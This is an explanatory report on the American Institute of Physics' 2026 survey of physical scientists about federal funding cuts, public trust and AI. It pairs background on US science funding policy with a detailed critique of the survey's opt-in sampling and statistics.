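# The 2026 American Institute of Physics survey: physical scientists on funding cuts, public trust and AI

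## AIP and the federal policies behind its questions

The American Institute of Physics (AIP) is a US federation of physical science societies that also runs a research institute and a science policy news service. In summer 2026 its statistics team surveyed members of eleven societies about their careers, the effects of federal policy on their work and the issues facing science. AIP published the results on 31 August. *Findings from the 2026 Cross-Society Survey* (Owens, White and Chu, 2026) reports that 74% of respondents put federal funding among the three most important issues, 61% public trust in science and 49% artificial intelligence (AI). It also reports that 19% had lost funding for planned work.

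AIP asked about federal policy in general, without naming any particular law or decision. One question was whether "changes in federal policy or funding" had affected people's employment since 1 January 2025. Others asked how US policies since 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump began his second term, had affected recruitment, conference travel and careers. Respondents relied on memory for the specifics, so someone who ticked "lost funding" might have been thinking of a terminated grant or of a call for proposals that never opened.

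### The federation, its statisticians and its news service

Leaders of American physics founded AIP in 1931, when the Great Depression had left research short of money. According to AIP (2026), their aim was largely to save societies money by sharing the work of publishing journals and keeping membership lists. Most physicists are still connected to AIP indirectly, through a member society such as the American Physical Society (APS) or the American Astronomical Society (AAS).

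AIP has ten core Member Societies, each with a seat on its board. Their fields include physics, astronomy, physics teaching, medical physics, acoustics, meteorology and rheology, the study of how matter flows. They had 116,000 members in 2021, according to AIP's *American Institute of Physics Selects Kevin Watkins as Chief Federation Officer* (2021). Affiliates are a looser class, which AIP (2026) opens to any non-profit, educational or government organisation with similar purposes. The term "Member Organization" covers both classes. Six Member Societies and five other organisations passed the 2026 survey on to their members.

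The statistics team has counted physics students, degrees, faculty, salaries and jobs for more than three decades. Societies also hire it to survey their own members, according to AIP's *Statistical Research*. The 2026 survey grew out of that work. Owens (2026) writes in *2026 AIP Research Agenda* that several Member Societies had asked for help understanding their members' jobs and needs. The agenda also includes a separate project to document the effects of the Trump administration's policies and "support action across physical science communities".

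AIP's news service, FYI, has covered federal science policy since 1989. It offers a weekly newsletter and trackers for agency budgets and science bills (AIP, *FYI*). Its writers call it nonpartisan and issue no calls to action, according to AIP's *News You Can Use*. FYI reported the survey's results on the day they were published, in McKenzie's (2026) *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists*.

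AIP has a stake in the subject. In 2025 its board set aside $200,000 for Member Societies that had lost federal funding. APS and the American Association of Physics Teachers, two of the societies that later distributed the survey, both benefited. In the annual report announcing the money, AIP wrote of "a time when science is under attack". This stake helps explain why AIP asked about harm from federal policy in such detail, but it isn't a reason to doubt the tallies.

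### How a grant reaches a researcher

The money for a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant to an astronomer at a state university is first proposed in a draft budget that NSF writes for itself. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, reviews and revises the draft, and the president sends it to Congress with those of other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) describes this process. A fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. The president's request is due on the first Monday of the February before the fiscal year begins. The FY2027 request arrived on 3 April 2026, about two months late.

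The president's budget request is not binding. Congress decides what each agency may spend by passing an appropriation, and it largely rejected the cuts requested for FY2026, according to FABBS's *President's FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026). Lawmakers generally set amounts for broad accounts and let the agency decide much of the division. NSF's main research account, for example, supports the Directorate for Mathematical and Physical Sciences (MPS), where the astronomer's proposal would go. When Congress is late, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that continues funding, usually at the previous year's level. Such laws funded NSF for all of FY2025, and the first one for FY2026 came on 12 November 2025, six weeks into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026).

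After Congress appropriates the money, the agency still has to award it. Scientists from outside NSF judge the proposals, and NSF chooses among them and commits the funds. Without any vote in Congress, the agency can make awards slowly, stop a grant halfway or change what it supports. In March 2025 the president cancelled $234 million for NSF construction projects by rejecting Congress's designation of the sum as emergency spending. Democrats on the House Science Committee found that officials had begun in 2025 to carry out cuts at NASA that Congress had not approved, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill* endorses that account. So researchers can lose grants in a year when the appropriation hardly changes. APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026) reported that in the spring of 2026, with FY2026 funding settled, NSF was making awards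 far more slowly than usual.

The award goes to the university, which manages the money and charges the project's costs to the award. The astronomer directs the research, hires a student or a postdoctoral researcher and buys equipment, all within the budget NSF approved.

Physical scientists rely on different federal agencies depending on their field. NSF supports basic research and education across the nonmedical sciences and engineering, and provides roughly a quarter of federal funding for basic research at colleges and universities. The Department of Energy (DOE) is the largest funder of physical science and supports both national laboratories and university groups. NASA pays for space missions and for grants to the scientists who use them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds biomedical research, so it matters more to medical physicists than to astronomers. Nearly 83% of NIH's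 budget goes to research and training outside the agency, mostly as grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026).

### Indirect costs

Every federal research grant pays for direct and indirect costs. Direct costs are the expenses of a single project, such as salaries, supplies, travel and instruments. Indirect costs are the shared expenses of running the institution, such as building maintenance, libraries, payroll and purchasing. Nobody can say how much of a library a particular experiment uses, so each university negotiates a percentage with the government and adds it to its grants. The rates range from about 30% to 70%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2025).

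The indirect cost rate applies to only part of a project's direct costs. Suppose a project has $150,000 of direct costs, including $50,000 for a laser. Equipment is exempt, so a university with a 50% rate adds half of the remaining $100,000. The grant comes to $200,000, a quarter of which covers indirect costs. At a 15% rate, the university would add only $15,000, and the grant for the same research would be $165,000, or 17.5% less.

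The administration tried to make that change. NIH announced a 15% rate for indirect costs on 7 February 2025, covering existing grants as well as new ones, and DOE, NSF and the Department of Defense followed with their own versions by mid-May. NIH argued that private foundations pay universities much lower rates, that universities accept those grants anyway, and that more money should go directly to science. University associations replied that the rates are not comparable, because foundations count as direct some costs that the government counts as indirect. Critics of the existing system are right that it is opaque, since there is no public database of the negotiated rates. But a flat cap would do the most harm to the public and smaller universities that have little private money to fill the gap.

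A federal court permanently blocked the NIH policy on 4 April 2025, and an appeals court upheld the ruling on 5 January 2026. In April 2026, the president's budget request again proposed the 15% cap for NIH. In a proposed rule on grants eight weeks later, OMB dropped the effort to cap rates, according to Times Higher Education's *White House aims to establish political oversight of federal grants* (2026).

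### What changed between January 2025 and summer 2026

Grants were affected first. NSF cancelled meetings of its expert review panels in late January 2025, and by early February its staff were searching thousands of existing projects for words that might conflict with the president's executive orders on gender and on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Over the spring, the reviews expanded to climate change, environmental justice and misinformation. NSF later terminated thousands of grants. This account comes from *Funding Cuts Hit Research Hard* in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, an AIP Member Organization. The administration also targeted particular universities, freezing more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard after Harvard refused to change its hiring and admissions policies. Harvard sued and won in September 2025. A judge ordered hundreds of NSF and NIH grants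 restored in a case that faculty groups at the University of California, Los Angeles, helped to bring.

In May 2025 the president asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half for FY2026. Citing "a constrained fiscal environment" in its budget document, NSF gave priority to AI, quantum information science and partnerships with industry, while the White House said it would eliminate all DEI-related programmes at the agency. The administration later justified cuts to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory, as an attack on "wasteful spending" and a "radical climate agenda", FYI reported. Jonathan Bagger, chief executive of the American Physical Society (2025), replied that the FY2026 cuts would close off opportunities for students and leave the scientific workforce unable to meet industry's needs. Congress rejected most of the proposed FY2026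 cuts. In April 2026 the president requested similar cuts for FY2027, again including more than half of NSF's budget, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026).

Eos also describes substantial staff cuts at NASA, NIH and the Environmental Protection Agency. NSF announced in May 2025 that it would abolish dozens of divisions, and DOE later merged six scientific advisory panels into one committee. The administration also fired all 22 members of the National Science Board, which governs NSF. Agencies need staff to run reviews and issue awards, so staff cuts can affect university laboratories even when the agencies that fund them have money.

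Early in 2025 the administration revoked the visas of more than 1,500 international students, amid arrests and detentions, then restored most of them in April. Eos links the measures to the administration's approach to immigration and to research security, the effort to protect US research from foreign interference. AIP also wrote its members a guide to a proposed $100,000 fee on H-1B visas, which US employers use to hire foreign specialists. International students make up most of the enrolment in many graduate science and engineering fields, so physics departments have a clear stake in visa policy. Kei Koizumi, a science policy researcher at George Washington University, told McKenzie that physical scientists "recognize the harm to recruiting international talent happening in labs everywhere."

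On 29 May 2026, OMB proposed to rewrite the rules for federal grants. The proposal built on an August 2025 executive order that gave political appointees the final say over awards and the power to end grants that no longer fit an agency's priorities (Taylor and Zhang, *FYI science policy news*, 2026). The administration presented the proposal as better oversight. The proposal aimed to bring all discretionary awards into line with current policy and executive orders (American Council on Education, *White House Proposal Signals Major Shift for U.S. Research Enterprise*, 2026). Scientists told the Associated Press that it would hand research funding to partisans without relevant expertise (*White House moves to give political appointees more power over federal grants*, 2026). APS's leaders wrote in a letter that it would "let political preference override expert peer review" (quoted in APS News,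 *White House plan to take over federal grantmaking draws criticism from science*, 2026).

The rule might also have required researchers to get government approval to spend grant money on conferences, publications or work with colleagues abroad. Feder (2026) reports in *Science organizations mobilize against politicizing purse strings* that Congress has since put the rule on hold until at least 11 December 2026. But it was still a threat in the summer, when APS sent its members AIP's questions and was also urging them to object to the rule.

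### Opt-in surveys, random samples and bases

Feder reports that APS analysed nearly 41,000 distinct public comments that took a clear position on that rule, and 98.9% opposed it. This figure can't be taken as the share of Americans, or even of scientists, who opposed the rule, because the comments came from people who cared enough to write, many of them after their societies had asked them to.

AIP's *2026 Career, Work, and Current Issues Survey* (2026) was opt-in. The societies sent out a link, and recipients chose whether to reply. AIP asked people who received several invitations to answer only once, but this does not correct for differences in who chooses to answer. If 10% of a society's members have lost a grant, and those members are twice as likely as the rest to reply, the survey will show a loss rate of about 18%. Doubling the number of replies would not reduce this error, and it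 cannot be detected from the replies alone.

A random sample avoids this because members don't select themselves. The researcher draws names by lottery from a complete list, so everyone has a known chance of selection. If all 1,000 people in such a sample answer and half say yes, the margin of error is about three percentage points by the standard formula, 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000). In practice some people refuse, which brings back part of the problem, but the researcher knows how many refused and can often compare them with those who replied.

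Each percentage also depends on its base, the group of respondents it is calculated from. The base can change from one question to the next, because people skip questions or because a question concerns only some of them. *Careers, Identity, and Change Across the Physical Sciences* (Owens, 2026) reports one of AIP's headline figures, that 59% of respondents living abroad changed or cancelled plans to attend a meeting in the US. The base for that figure is respondents abroad who had such plans. Among all respondents abroad who answered the question, including those who had never planned to go, the figure is 44%.

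## What the AIP survey asked and found

AIP's questionnaire had 16 numbered questions. Respondents first gave their professional identity, degree, job and society memberships. They then answered five questions on US policy since January 2025, covering work, recruitment, conferences and visas, and a sixth on whether they would encourage young people to enter the field. They chose the most important issues facing science only after that, in question 13.

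This order could have influenced their choices, because people who had just recalled lost grants and cancelled trips would have had federal policy on their minds. AIP had also introduced the survey as coming at a time of "significant change in funding, policy, and workforce dynamics". Both probably led a few people to choose federal funding, but the effect can't have been very strong. The earlier questions covered visas and recruitment at greater length than funding, yet only 10% of respondents chose visas for scholars and 10% chose visas for students.

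### Professional identities and the 2004 profile

Owens and colleagues report that 27% of respondents identified primarily as astronomers or astrophysicists, 25% as physicists, 16% as medical physicists and 12% as educators. About three-quarters named at least one further identity, which McKenzie took as a sign of how interdisciplinary the physical sciences are. Some pairs, such as crystallographer and chemist, fit that reading, but the most common pair, at 13%, was physicist and educator, which describes almost any physics professor.

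AIP (2026) wrote in its May newsletter that it had not surveyed across its member organisations since 2004. The tables from that survey, AIP's *Society Membership Profile* (2004), cover US residents who belonged to ten Member Societies. The 2026 respondents also include people living abroad and members of affiliated organisations such as SPIE, the optics society. Owens writes that members described their professions in a similarly wide range of ways in 2004, but calls the two surveys "not directly comparable". The 2004 profile therefore can't show whether physical scientists have become more worried, and it provides no baseline for questions about policy since January 2025.

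An even older AIP survey shows how much the mix of professions depends on who replies. In a random sample of US members in 1979, 60% called themselves physicists and only 4% astronomers, according to Beverly Fearn Porter's *AIP Member Societies entering the 1980's*. More than a quarter of the 2026 respondents were astronomers, but astronomers' share of the membership almost certainly did not grow that much. Much of the difference is explained by the third of 2026 respondents who belonged to the American Astronomical Society. AIP also listed "medical physicist" as a separate answer in 2026, which took people out of the "physicist" category.

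### The most important issues

Respondents could tick up to three of eleven listed issues or write in one of their own. The table gives the percentage who chose each issue among the 1,844 US residents and 262 residents of other countries who answered.

| Issue | US residents | Residents abroad | All (2,106) | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funding for science | 76% | 57% | 74% | Yes |
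| Public trust in science | 63% | 48% | 61% | Yes |
| Artificial intelligence | 48% | 55% | 49% | No |
| Educational pipeline for scientists | 24% | 16% | 23% | Yes |
| Climate change | 17% | 23% | 18% | Yes |
| Research integrity | 15% | 24% | 16% | Yes |
| Eliminating barriers to access and opportunities | 15% | 16% | 15% | No |
| Visas for international scholars | 9% | 20% | 10% | Yes |
| Visas for international students | 10% | 12% | 10% | No |
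| Other funding for science | 6% | 12% | 7% | Yes |
| Indirect costs for government grants | 6% | 2% | 6% | Yes |
| Other, not listed | 5% | 7% | 5% | No |

AIP tested the differences between US and foreign residents for statistical significance at the 0.05 level. A difference passes this test if, between two groups with the same views, chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The test assumes random samples, which AIP did not have, so it is only a rough guide to which differences are too large to attribute to chance.

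Among US residents, 48% ticked AI, compared with 55% of residents abroad, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. AIP asked a follow-up question only of people who had ticked AI, and 881 US residents and 142 residents abroad answered it. If those were all the people who ticked AI, chance would produce a gap that large about 5.2% of the time. One more foreign resident ticking AI would have brought the figure below 5%. There were too few foreign respondents to tell whether the two groups differ on AI.

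The percentages in the last column of figures add up to 294. Respondents could choose up to three issues, so the maximum is 300 and they chose 2.94 each on average. Even if AIP had rounded every figure up by half a point, at least 88% of respondents must have chosen three. This is not unusual. *2004 US Member Survey* (Chu, 2004) reports that APS members who could give up to three reasons for joining the society gave 2.9 on average.

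Nearly everyone used all their choices, so choosing one issue left less room for others. A physicist who thinks climate change is a grave problem but ranks it fourth is among the 82% who did not choose it. This limit also complicates the comparison between countries. Respondents living outside the US were 19 points less likely than US residents to choose federal funding, which is unsurprising because the US government is not their own, and 15 points less likely to choose public trust. That left them about a third of a choice more per person for other issues. They chose research integrity, visas for scholars, climate change and AI more often than US residents did, but this could have happened even if they cared no more about those issues.

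Chu's survey, which AIP ran for APS in 2004, went to about 5,000 randomly chosen US members, and 61% replied. They rated how much priority APS should give each of 13 issues. On a five-point scale, 85% gave federal funding for science one of the top two ratings, 82% the public perception of science, and 72% environmental issues related to physics. Respondents gave high ratings to between seven and eight issues on average. Because they rated each issue separately, they could endorse nearly all of them, whereas AIP's 2026 respondents had to leave out most of their list. The 18% for climate change in 2026 therefore doesn't show that physicists have lost interest in the environment.

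Federal funding and the public's view of science also led the 2004 ratings, two decades before the cuts of 2025. APS members were rating what their society should work on, which is a different question, but it seems that physicists put these two issues first in ordinary times as well. Some of the 74% and the 61% must reflect that usual ranking. AI was not on the 2004 list, so its third place in 2026 is the newest part of the ranking. It was also the first item listed in 2026, and people sometimes favour the options they see first. AIP does not report shuffling the order.

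Only 6% chose indirect costs, despite the fight over the 15% cap. Michele Hujber, writing for SSTI, a US non-profit that promotes innovation policy, called the figure surprisingly low and joked that university researchers may understand indirect costs no better than their opponents in Washington do. A simpler explanation is that respondents had three choices, and because the cap is a cut in federal funding, someone worried about it could tick "federal funding for science" and use the other two for something else. The courts had also blocked the NIH cap by the time AIP sent out the survey.

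AIP asked respondents for "important issues" and for the most important ones "today". McKenzie's report calls these "leading worries" and describes federal spending as the top concern "for the future". Owens also writes of "leading concerns for the future". "Worry" is a reasonable word for funding, because few respondents had anything good to say about recent policy, so there can't have been many who ticked federal funding because they think Washington spends too much on science. It is a much less reliable word for AI, which a scientist might call important because of what it can do for research.

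### The follow-up question on AI

AIP then asked the people who had chosen AI for "the reasoning behind this concern". They could answer that AI can be beneficial to our future, detrimental, or both, or they could write in another reason. In the US, 83% answered "both", 12% "detrimental" and 5% "beneficial". Abroad, the figures were 77%, 10% and 13%. AIP marks the difference between the two groups as significant, and most of it comes from the larger share abroad who saw only benefits.

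These percentages cover only the 49% of respondents who chose AI. In that group, 12% of the 881 US residents (about 106 people) and 10% of the 142 residents abroad (about 14) called AI purely detrimental. Together they make up 120 of the 2,106 respondents, or just under 6%. By the same calculation, 40% of all respondents chose AI and answered "both", and 3% chose it and saw only benefits. The remaining 51% did not choose AI.

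Neither the 49% nor the 6% is the share of all respondents who think AI is harmful, because a physicist who considers AI a threat, but a less urgent one than funding, public trust and climate change, would not have seen the follow-up question.

"Both" was also a very easy answer to give. An astronomer who relies on AI to write code but complains about students' homework would choose it, and so would a colleague who expects a catastrophe but admires what AI has done for mathematics. AIP did not ask which effects people had in mind, how likely they thought them or whether the good outweighed the bad. McKenzie wrote that the answers reflected "nuanced feelings about the technology". Some respondents surely have such feelings, but we can't tell that from their choice of "both". The question's use of the word "concern" may also have discouraged purely positive answers, since it asked people to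 explain a worry they might not have had.

### Lost funding and jobs

Question 7, on employment and work opportunities, let respondents tick every effect that applied to them. Of the 2,185 who answered:

- 61% reported no impact
- 19% had lost funding for a planned activity, such as a grant or contract
- 4% had had their hours or responsibilities reduced
- 2% had lost a job or position
- 2% had retired or taken a buyout earlier than they intended
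- 12% did not know
- 4% preferred not to respond.

Owens suggests that people who chose "prefer not to respond" found the subject sensitive. If nobody who ticked "no impact", "I don't know" or "prefer not to respond" also ticked an effect, about 23% of respondents reported at least one effect. In that case, some must have reported more than one, because the percentages for the four effects add up to 27%.

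The 19% is roughly 415 people. It does not measure how many grants or how much money they lost. Five members of a research group could all report the same terminated grant, and a small travel award counts as much as a five-year project. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether federal policy was the cause, which is easy when an agency sends a termination letter and much harder when a proposal fails in a year with fewer awards.

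According to the summary at the top of McKenzie's article, nearly a fifth of physical scientists "have lost federal funding since early 2025". AIP's question was broader, and could also cover researchers who lost seed grants because their university expected less money from Washington. But since AIP asked specifically about the effects of federal policy, most of the lost funding was probably federal. The change of wording therefore matters less than the generalization from survey respondents to all physical scientists.

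Kei Koizumi, the science policy researcher whom McKenzie interviewed about the results, said that many grants "have been cut at DOE, NASA and NSF" and that the responses reflected those cuts. He added, "It's not all at NIH." The survey can't confirm this because AIP did not ask who had provided the lost money. His explanation is plausible given the agencies' known cuts and the respondents' fields, though the medical physicists among them may well have lost NIH grants.

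Koizumi is well placed to judge because he used to direct the research budget programme at the American Association for the Advancement of Science. McKenzie's article leaves out his political commitments. He was President Biden's appointee at the White House science office from January 2021 to January 2025, according to George Washington University's profile, *Kei Koizumi*. He is now a senior adviser to an advocacy group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, according to its *Kei Koizumi* page. These ties don't make him wrong about the grants, but readers should know that he served the previous administration because he was the only outside expert McKenzie quoted.

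### Recruitment and visas

Respondents were far more likely to see harm to the US than to report harm to themselves. When asked how US policies had affected the recruitment of international science and engineering talent to the US, 74% of US residents and 56% of those living abroad said the effect was negative. Only 5% in the US and 6% abroad saw no change or a positive effect. The rest, 21% in the US and 38% abroad, did not know.

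Most of the gap between the two groups comes from respondents who said they did not know. Among those who gave a definite answer, 94% in the US and 90% abroad saw a negative effect. AIP offered five answers, from "very negative" to "very positive", but merged them for publication, so the published results don't show how many respondents chose "very negative".

These answers are opinions about a national trend. Some respondents will have seen a student turn down an offer or a postdoc fail to get a visa, while others will have read about such cases in the news. Hujber misread the figure for respondents living abroad, writing that 56% had themselves "experienced a negative impact from recent policies". AIP had asked them about recruitment to the US, which might not have affected them.

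Far fewer respondents, only 9%, said that changes in visa or immigration policy had damaged their own careers, with no significant difference between academics (10%) and everyone else (8%). The rate probably differs greatly between citizens and non-citizens. AIP asked US residents about their citizenship but did not publish separate visa results for non-citizens, who have the most to lose. That breakdown would be more useful than the one by sector to a scientific society deciding whom to help.

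### Conference plans

AIP asked one question about conferences in the US and one about conferences elsewhere. For each, respondents could answer that US policy changes had made them change or cancel their plans, that the policy changes had not done so, or that they had no plans to attend. The last column below excludes people who had no plans.

| Respondents and meeting | Changed or cancelled | Did not change | Had no plans | Changed, of those with plans |
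|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents abroad, meeting in the US | 44% | 31% | 25% | 59% |
| US residents, meeting in the US | 21% | 57% | 23% | 27% |
| US residents, meeting outside the US | 19% | 32% | 49% | 37% |
| Residents abroad, meeting outside the US | 20% | 60% | 20% | 25% |

AIP's headline figure of 59%, in the first row, is the share of people with plans who changed them, or about 113 of 192. It is calculated by dividing the 44% who changed their plans by the 75% who had any (44 plus 31).

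Restricting the base this way makes sense because people who never meant to travel had no trip to cancel, but it may miss some of the effect. A German physicist who decided in early 2025 not to consider American conferences, for example, would probably have ticked "no plans". On the other hand, the 59% includes people who changed their plans without giving them up, for instance by attending online.

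Among US residents who had planned to attend a meeting outside the US, 37% changed or cancelled their plans, a figure AIP did not highlight. That is about 350 people, three times as many as the foreign residents who changed plans for a US meeting.

McKenzie attributed the 59% to "US visa and immigration policy changes", but AIP had asked only about "US policy changes". Some people may have lost the grant that would have paid for the trip, or stayed away in protest. Visas can't be the whole explanation, because 21% of US residents, who need no visa to travel within the country, changed or cancelled plans for a meeting there. Visa and border worries may still be the main reason among foreign residents, but AIP's tables do not separate these worries from other reasons. McKenzie made the same substitution in the caption to a chart on recruitment, where AIP had again asked about US policies in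 general.

In its August newsletter, AIP (2026) said that "most respondents report negative or adverse impacts" from federal policy changes. This is clearly true only if it includes opinions about recruitment, which a majority said policy had harmed. However, 61% reported no impact on their own employment or work, and AIP has not published the share who reported at least one personal effect of any kind. The 23% with some effect on their work, the 24% who changed plans for a US meeting, the 19% who changed plans for a foreign one and the 9% with visa trouble add up to 75%. Many people must be counted more than once in that total, since someone who loses a grant often loses travel money too, so the figures don't show whether a majority were personally affected.

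### Encouraging young people

Most respondents would still recommend the physical sciences as a career. Overall, 54% would "definitely" encourage interested and talented young people to pursue one, 24% "probably" and 18% "possibly", while 2% would not and 2% did not know. Residents abroad were somewhat more likely than US residents to answer "definitely" (58% against 53%), and AIP marks the difference between the two groups' answers as significant.

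Owens reads this as continued confidence in scientific careers. Koizumi also found it encouraging, and told McKenzie it suggests that respondents see the situation as "a short-term one that we will get through". That is possible, but AIP did not ask how long respondents expected the trouble to last. A professor might expect a bad decade for research funding and still recommend a physics degree, because physics graduates find work in many other fields or because physics is worth doing. AIP also published no earlier figure, so 54% could be a steep fall from a few years ago or no change.

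The answer options also made a positive result more likely. AIP offered three degrees of encouragement but only one negative answer, "No, not at all", so a respondent with serious doubts had little option but to choose "possibly". If "possibly" counts as lukewarm, one in five respondents was lukewarm or worse about recommending the profession, even to a young person with the interest and talent for it.

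## Who answered, and how far the figures can be generalised

Eleven societies encouraged their members to take AIP's opt-in survey. Of the 2,384 people who answered at least part of the questionnaire, 2,172 finished it. The results cover the 2,249 who said they belonged to an AIP Member Organization. The other 135 named no society or stopped before reaching that question.

Owens and colleagues warn that the results "may not be representative of the entire AIP community" and ask readers to treat them as a description of the people who took part. They don't report how many members received the link or whether the societies sent reminders, so nobody can calculate an exact response rate.

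The 2026 response rate was certainly low. APS (2015) emailed a random 30% of its members and received 2,596 replies, more than AIP got in 2026 from eleven societies combined. The 2015 response rate was only 7.2% after the first email but reached 22.1% after two reminders. When AIP's statisticians ran a survey for APS in 2008, 45% of the regular members they contacted in the US replied, as did 56% of those abroad (Chu, Dollison and Czujko, 2009).

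### Too many astronomers, too few students

AAS members were about six and a half times as likely as APS members to be among the AIP survey's respondents. APS members made up 36% of respondents, about 810 people, or 1.6% of the 50,864 members APS had in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. AAS members made up 34%, about 765 people, or 10.4% of the society's 7,376 members in July 2024, the latest count in its *2024 Annual Report* (2026).

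Owens acknowledges that participation varied among the societies. Most respondents belonged to APS, AAS, the American Association of Physics Teachers or the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. The Microscopy Society of America and the Society of Vacuum Coaters also sent out the link, but members of each made up less than 1% of respondents, or at most 22 people. The American Geophysical Union did not take part, yet 6% of respondents belonged to it, presumably because they also belonged to a society that did.

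NSF's astronomy grants have fallen especially steeply, so the excess of astronomers may have raised the share of respondents who reported losing funding, though probably not by much. Suppose 25% of the AAS members who replied and 16% of the other respondents had lost funding, which would produce the 19% that AIP reports. If AAS members had made up 10% of respondents instead of 34%, the overall figure would have been 17%.

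The respondents were also well established. Of them, 78% had a doctorate, 67% worked full-time and 21% were retired. About 12% lived outside the US. The table compares the respondents with the two societies' membership records.

| | APS members | AAS members | Survey respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 41% (2024) | 23% | 5% |
| Senior or emeritus members; retired respondents | 9% (2024) | 11% | 21% |
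| Living outside the US | 22% (2025) | 10% | 12% |

The APS figures for students and senior members come from its *Annual Report 2024*, whose categories don't exactly match AIP's. A doctoral student with a paid research post may have told AIP that they were employed, and some retired physicists are lifetime rather than senior members of APS. Those mismatches can't explain the whole gap, because undergraduates alone made up 18% of APS in 2024, while no more than 2% of AIP's respondents lacked a bachelor's degree.

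The survey mostly reflects the views of people who already have careers in physical science or have finished them. This is a particular weakness in the question about encouraging young people to enter the field, because very few respondents were young people deciding whether to stay in it.

### The 19% as a worked example

About 415 of the 2,185 people who answered the question about work (19%) had lost funding. If the 2,185 were a random sample, the margin of error would be 1.6 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.19 × 0.81 / 2,185)), and the true figure for all members would probably lie between 17.4% and 20.6%.

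AIP is right not to publish a margin of error, because the formula measures only the error that comes from random sampling. If the societies wrote to every member, there was no sampling error, and the uncertainty comes from who replied and how accurately they answered.

The 19% is also an average across people who had very different amounts of funding to lose. Retired scientists, for example, rarely have grants. If no retired respondent lost funding, all 415 who did were among the 79% who had not retired, and the rate in that group was 24%. If nobody living abroad lost funding either, and respondents abroad were as likely to be retired as those in the US, the rate among US residents who had not retired was about 27%.

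These are illustrations, because AIP has not published a breakdown of the 19% by employment or residence. The 24% is also an upper limit, since some retired respondents must have lost funding. AIP asked for people's employment status on 31 December 2025, so an astronomer who lost a grant in April and retired in September counts as retired.

Many of the remaining respondents had little federal research money to begin with. Only 38% of those in work named research as their main activity, while 28% mainly taught and 16% mainly cared for patients. Some of the teachers are professors with large grants, but others teach in schools. The rate among people who depended on a grant was probably well above 19%, and that rate would be the most useful figure to a funding agency or a university. AIP has the data to estimate it, at least for its respondents.

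### Who chose to reply

Self-selection could distort the 19% figure much more than random error would. If members who lost funding were *k* times as likely to reply as other members, the true share who lost funding would be 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.81*k*).

| Members who lost funding were... | True share that would produce 19% in the survey |
|---|---|
| half as likely to reply | 32% |
| equally likely to reply | 19% |
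| one and a half times as likely | 14% |
| twice as likely | 10% |
| three times as likely | 7% |

When few people reply, a small difference in response rates can produce these ratios. "Twice as likely" could mean that four in every 100 affected members answered, compared with two in every 100 of the rest. A scientist who has just lost a grant has more reason to spend 10 to 15 minutes on a questionnaire about federal policy than a colleague whose work is going well.

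The societies had also spent the previous year asking their members to speak up about this subject. AAS's *Advocacy Wins in 2025* (2025) counts more than 2,600 people who had written to Congress by that November, a number equal to about a third of the society's membership. People who had already answered one AAS appeal about federal science were probably more willing to open the next email, which might be one reason so many astronomers took part.

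Self-selection can also lead the survey to understate harm. A postdoc who lost a position in 2025 and took a job in finance may have let their society membership lapse and so never received AIP's link. Non-citizens and government scientists may have hesitated to give details of their jobs and their views on federal policy, even though AIP promised confidentiality.

There is some evidence that people are leaving societies in a neighbouring field. Goliath (2026), in *AABA Membership Chair Report*, says that membership of the American Association of Biological Anthropologists is down 6.3%, apparently because of federal funding constraints and the political climate. But that figure compares a February 2026 count with the total at the end of 2025, and some people may not have renewed yet. Compared with March 2025, the fall is only 2.8%.

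Membership figures show no sign of an exodus from physics so far. APS grew from 50,389 members in 2024 to 50,864 in 2025, and its US membership also rose slightly. Both APS and AAS waive fees for scientists hit by the cuts, which should keep some of them on the mailing lists. Membership can stay steady while people leave if new students replace them, but the number of affected scientists missing from the lists would have to be large to offset even a modest difference in willingness to reply.

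The share of all society members who lost funding is therefore probably below 19%. Students were underrepresented among the respondents, which also suggests a lower share, because most students hold no grants of their own. The rate could still be well above 19% among working researchers with federal grants, who are only part of the membership.

Unfinished questionnaires are a much smaller problem. Of the 2,249 society members, 143 did not answer the question about the most important issues. Federal funding would still come first if none of them had chosen it, though its share would fall from 74% to 69%. If all of them had chosen it, its share would rise to 76%.

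### Significance tests and the list of issues

AIP published no margins of error, but it tested whether US residents and residents abroad gave significantly different answers. Survey researchers disagree about whether such calculations are appropriate for opt-in surveys. Langer (2026), a pollster, quotes a warning from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "is misleading". Yet AAPOR (2016) lists the ordinary random-sample formula among four common ways to estimate the precision of non-random samples. *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments* (2011) is stricter, calling it a "category mistake" to draw statistical inferences from convenience samples, which consist of whoever was easiest to reach.

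A significance test can still describe the respondents themselves. If the labels "US" and "abroad" were assigned at random to the 2,106 sets of answers about important issues, a gap as large as the 19 points AIP found on federal funding would almost never appear, so the two groups of respondents really did answer differently. AIP ran the test on 12 issues and found significant differences on eight. If residence had made no difference to any of them, about 0.6 significant results would be expected by chance.

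The test can't establish that the same gaps exist among members who didn't respond. A physicist in Germany with no American collaborators has little reason to answer questions about US policy, so the respondents abroad probably have closer ties to the US than most foreign members do. If so, the real gap on federal funding is wider than 19 points. The low response rate from abroad is consistent with this, since foreign members were more willing than US members to respond in 2008.

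The list of issues also limits how far the ranking generalises, and a random sample would not have fixed that. AIP offered 11 issues, some much broader than others. "Federal funding for science" covers both student stipends and space telescopes, while visas are split into two items, one for scholars and one for students. 10% of respondents chose each visa item. If AIP had combined them and no respondent had ticked both, visas would have reached about 20% and replaced climate change in fifth place.

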